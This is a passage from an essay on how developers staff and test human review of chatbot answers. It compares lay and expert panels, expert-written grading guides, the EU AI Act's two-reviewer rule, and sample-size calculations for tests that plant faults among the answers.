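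In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) found many faults of this kind. They divided chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases into short sections, and reviewers marked the factual errors. The reviewers included medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers, so a real lay panel would probably have missed more. The reviewers disagreed on 402 sections. GPT-5, which also checked the answers, flagged another 389 sections that no reviewer had marked.

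Medical experts then judged 834 suspect sections and found errors in 703. They rejected only 62 of all the sections GPT-5 had flagged, so they must have confirmed at least 327 of the 389. If the experts had seen only the disputed sections, they would have missed nearly half of the errors they confirmed.

The experts may have been too ready to find errors, because they judged only suspect sections and read comments about the suspected error before their final verdict. When two of them judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because they called almost everything an error. Still, fact-checkers who had to find evidence for their verdicts confirmed at least 311 of the 389.

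A developer can measure the faults its lay reviewers miss by also sending experts a random sample of the answers that every lay reviewer passed. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for clinical trial documents, in which experts check the AI's low-confidence decisions and a random sample. If experts find six faulty answers in a sample of 200, the fault rate among all unanimously passed answers is probably between about 1% and 6%.

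Unanimous lay verdicts are more reliable on some questions than on others. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert labelled 120 German TikTok comments for hate speech and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. *CleanPatrick* (2025) compared medical crowd workers with dermatologists in checking an image collection. The two groups agreed on 96% of images when judging whether an image was off topic or a near duplicate, but on only 67% when judging whether its label was wrong. A developer might therefore send every drug question to an expert and let lay reviewers judge whether replies are polite.

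Medical researchers have used this kind of screening on a large scale. Volunteers for Cochrane Crowd, who need no background in research or health, read the titles and abstracts of studies and reject those that don't belong in a review. According to *Crowdsourcing citation-screening in a mixed-studies systematic review*, they first complete a training module, and several volunteers judge each record.

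| | Records screened | Share left for the experts | Eligible studies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review on social anxiety | 10,198 | 7% | 14 of 123 (11%) |
| Four reviews on COVID-19 | about 14,300 | 28% | 4 of 109 (4%) |

The figures come from *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* and *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*. The volunteers on the COVID-19 reviews left more work for the experts and missed fewer studies than in the anxiety review. Leaving more work for the experts may not fully explain the difference, because the anxiety review also had unusually complicated rules and its training included only five practice records.

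*Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes* describes a safer arrangement, in which the crowd could replace one of two experts. The crowd and one researcher screened each record separately, and another researcher settled any disagreement. This saves less money than replacing both experts, but the researcher who reads every record can still catch a fault that the whole crowd misses.

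### Experts write the guide and others apply it

A developer can instead have experts list what a good answer must contain, and have lay reviewers check each answer against the list. For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist might write "warns that ibuprofen with lisinopril can harm the kidneys". A lay reviewer who had never heard of the interaction could then check whether an answer includes the warning.

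*Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) examined what experts would put in such a guide. Five dietitians and five maths teachers wrote criteria for answers to three questions in their field. People who had used a dietitian or tutor did the same, and so did GPT-4o. All of them wrote criteria after reading the question and could revise them after seeing three AI answers.

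For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for both fibre and protein. A lay user asked for "high fiber foods", and GPT-4o's criterion was that the answer include possible substitutes. A lay reviewer could check the dietitian's criterion against a packet, but would have to guess what counted as "high" fibre.

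The experts' criteria were more detailed than the lay users', but they left some things out. Lay users asked for bullet points, short answers and diagrams, while the maths teachers wrote no criteria about visual aids. Only GPT-4o's criteria covered whether an explanation suited the pupil's school year. The totals Szymanski and colleagues report for maths show that experts wrote slightly fewer criteria than lay users (14 compared with 15 before seeing the answers, and 19 compared with 20 afterwards), although the paper says experts wrote more in both fields.

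Szymanski and colleagues recommend involving experts before anyone sees the outputs. Participants rarely changed their original criteria after seeing the outputs, but they did add new ones in response. For example, some lay users added a criterion about hydration after an answer mentioned it. It is hard to tell whether such additions improve the guide or only copy what the AI wrote. Nobody in the study used the criteria to grade new answers, so the study doesn't show that the experts' guide would produce more accurate verdicts.

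Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had non-experts apply an expert guide in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The report is mainly about AI graders, and they describe the human comparison as a small, preliminary pilot. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded 48 AI answers to specialised biology questions, and three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays by school pupils. The researchers compared both groups' scores with experts' scores.

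| Average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale | Non-experts | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology answers written by AI | 19% | 12% |
| Essays written by pupils | 16% | 13% |

After the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage on biology shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was not statistically significant. They calculated that the pilot could reliably detect only differences of eight points or more. The report is also unclear about whether the non-experts could use outside help. Its main text mentions instructions that discouraged outside resources, but an appendix says that graders were neither encouraged to use the internet or AI nor discouraged from doing so.

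The pilot can't show how much the guide helped, because every non-expert who graded had it. The report also doesn't give how far a single expert's scores were from the three biologists' average, so 19% might be much worse than one expert would manage or only slightly worse.

Non-experts aren't necessarily much cheaper than experts. RAND's research assistants cost $60 an hour and took about five minutes per answer, so each answer cost about $5. At the same speed, an expert paid $95 an hour would cost about $8 per answer, and a worker from a crowd-work site, at the roughly $16 an hour that RAND estimates, would cost about $1.33.

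This arrangement typically fails when an answer has a fault that the guide doesn't cover. Suppose the pharmacist's list covers kidneys and blood pressure, but the user says she is 32 weeks pregnant, a stage at which ibuprofen can harm the baby. Every reviewer may give the reply full marks, and their agreement will make the verdict look reliable. A box for "something else seems wrong" would help if a reviewer suspects a problem. The expert should also read some of the highest-scoring answers, because the guide gives nobody a reason to question them.

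### Each group judges what it knows best

A developer can also have pharmacists check the medical content and patients judge clarity and tone, as Coyne proposes. The lay users' interest in layout and plain language gives some support to this division, but Szymanski and colleagues didn't test whether it improves verdicts.

Some faults get past both groups. A reply might say, "Don't take ibuprofen if your kidneys aren't working well." The pharmacists pass it because it is correct, and the patients because it is clear. But a user with undiagnosed kidney disease may think the warning doesn't apply to her. To catch this, the developer could ask patients what they would do after reading the reply, then have a pharmacist judge whether that would be safe.

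### A legal minimum of two reviewers

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum number of human checkers for remote biometric identification, in which an AI system identifies people without their active involvement by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. According to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the reason is the significant consequences of an incorrect match.

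The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of a stadium that uses camera footage to identify offenders after an incident. The two-person rule doesn't cover unlocking a phone with a face scan. It also doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those covered by this rule, to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review.

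The rule doesn't cover ordinary chatbot answers, but it contrasts with Husain's advice to rely on one expert. It requires two competent checkers, so neither a single expert nor two untrained people would be enough. They must also check separately, which matters because a second checker who copies the first adds no protection.

An inspector can easily count the reviewers, but it is harder to tell whether they catch mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess whether human oversight is effective. One way to test this is to give the reviewers some matches known to be false and see how many they catch.

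### Testing a replacement before making it

A developer can test a change of panel in the same way. Suppose it wants to replace panels of three lay reviewers with single physicians. The lay panels and the physicians should judge the same outputs under their normal working conditions. The developer should also keep each lay reviewer's verdict, so that it can compare individuals as well as panels.

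Some of the outputs should contain known faults. The developer could delete a warning, change a dose or reuse errors from earlier versions of the chatbot. Reviewers should not know which outputs these are or what the other panel decided. The developer should mix the test outputs into the ordinary queue, since reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully.

Neither panel should set the reference verdicts, because experts tend to appear more accurate when they are judged against other experts with the same blind spots. Where the developer inserted a fault, it can use its record of the change. For the other outputs, it needs reviewers from outside both panels who have reference works and plenty of time, and who don't see the panels' verdicts. They should check every output on which the panels disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree, since both panels may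 have made the same mistake.

The developer should record each fault's subject and severity before the test begins. An overall improvement can hide a dangerous change, as in this invented result:

| Faulty outputs passed | Lay panels | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 minor faults | 81 | 45 |
| 60 severe faults | 4 | 8 |
| All 1,060 faults | 85 (8%) | 53 (5%) |

The physicians do better overall but pass eight severe faults, twice as many as the other panel. With only 60 severe faults in the test, that difference could easily be chance, so a developer that cares most about severe faults should include many more of them in the test. Results for individual subjects have the same problem. If the physicians pass four of 50 faulty dermatology answers, their true false acceptance rate could plausibly be from 2% to 19%.

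### How many faulty outputs the test needs

Suppose the developer wants to detect a fall in false acceptance from 8% to 5%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance). If the panels judge separate samples, each needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

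faulty outputs, where p₁ is 0.08 and p₂ is 0.05. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. The result is about 1,060 per panel, or 2,120 in all. With only 100 per panel, the test would detect the fall about one time in seven, so finding "no significant difference" would say very little.

Ordinary traffic contains too few faulty answers to test a change of panel. If 1% of answers are faulty, a sample needs about 106,000 answers to include 1,060 faulty ones. Twenty physicians who together judge 400 answers a day would need 265 working days to get through the sample, and somebody else would have to establish which answers were faulty.

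Inserting faults makes the test feasible. If one answer in ten is faulty, the physicians need to read only 10,600 answers, which takes about 27 working days. The developer could finish faster by making half the answers faulty, but reviewers would probably notice and become more suspicious than they are in their normal work. Good answers are much easier to supply. A test for a change between 5% and 8% in false rejections needs about 1,060 good answers per panel, which the physicians could read in under three days.

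Giving both panels the same outputs reduces the number of faults the developer has to create. It can also make the test more precise, because the comparison then depends only on the faults that one panel catches and the other misses.

| Both panels miss | Only the lay panel misses | Only the physician misses | Faulty outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 7.6% | 4.6% | about 1,060 |
| 2% | 6% | 3% | about 780 |
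| 4% | 4% | 1% | about 430 |
| 5% | 3% | 0% | about 260 |

In every row, the lay panel misses 8% of faults and the physician misses 5%. The first row assumes that they err independently. Even then, the developer needs only 1,060 outputs, half as many as with separate samples, because both panels review the same ones. It needs fewer if the panels tend to miss the same faults, and about 1,130 if they never miss the same one. A pilot can give a rough estimate of the overlap, but a cautious developer would plan for at least 1,060.

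These numbers assume that reviewers within a panel are equally accurate. If some are more careless than others, the developer needs to test with more faults and should spread them over many reviewers. Testing two physicians on 530 faults each would reveal a lot about those two but little about the other 18.

The test should also continue after the switch, because a reviewer's accuracy can change when the model changes. One expert in Russell and colleagues' study caught every AI article in one batch and none in a later one. A developer that plants 20 new faults in the queue each week will have tested its panel on 1,040 after a year, and may notice a sharp decline within a few weeks.
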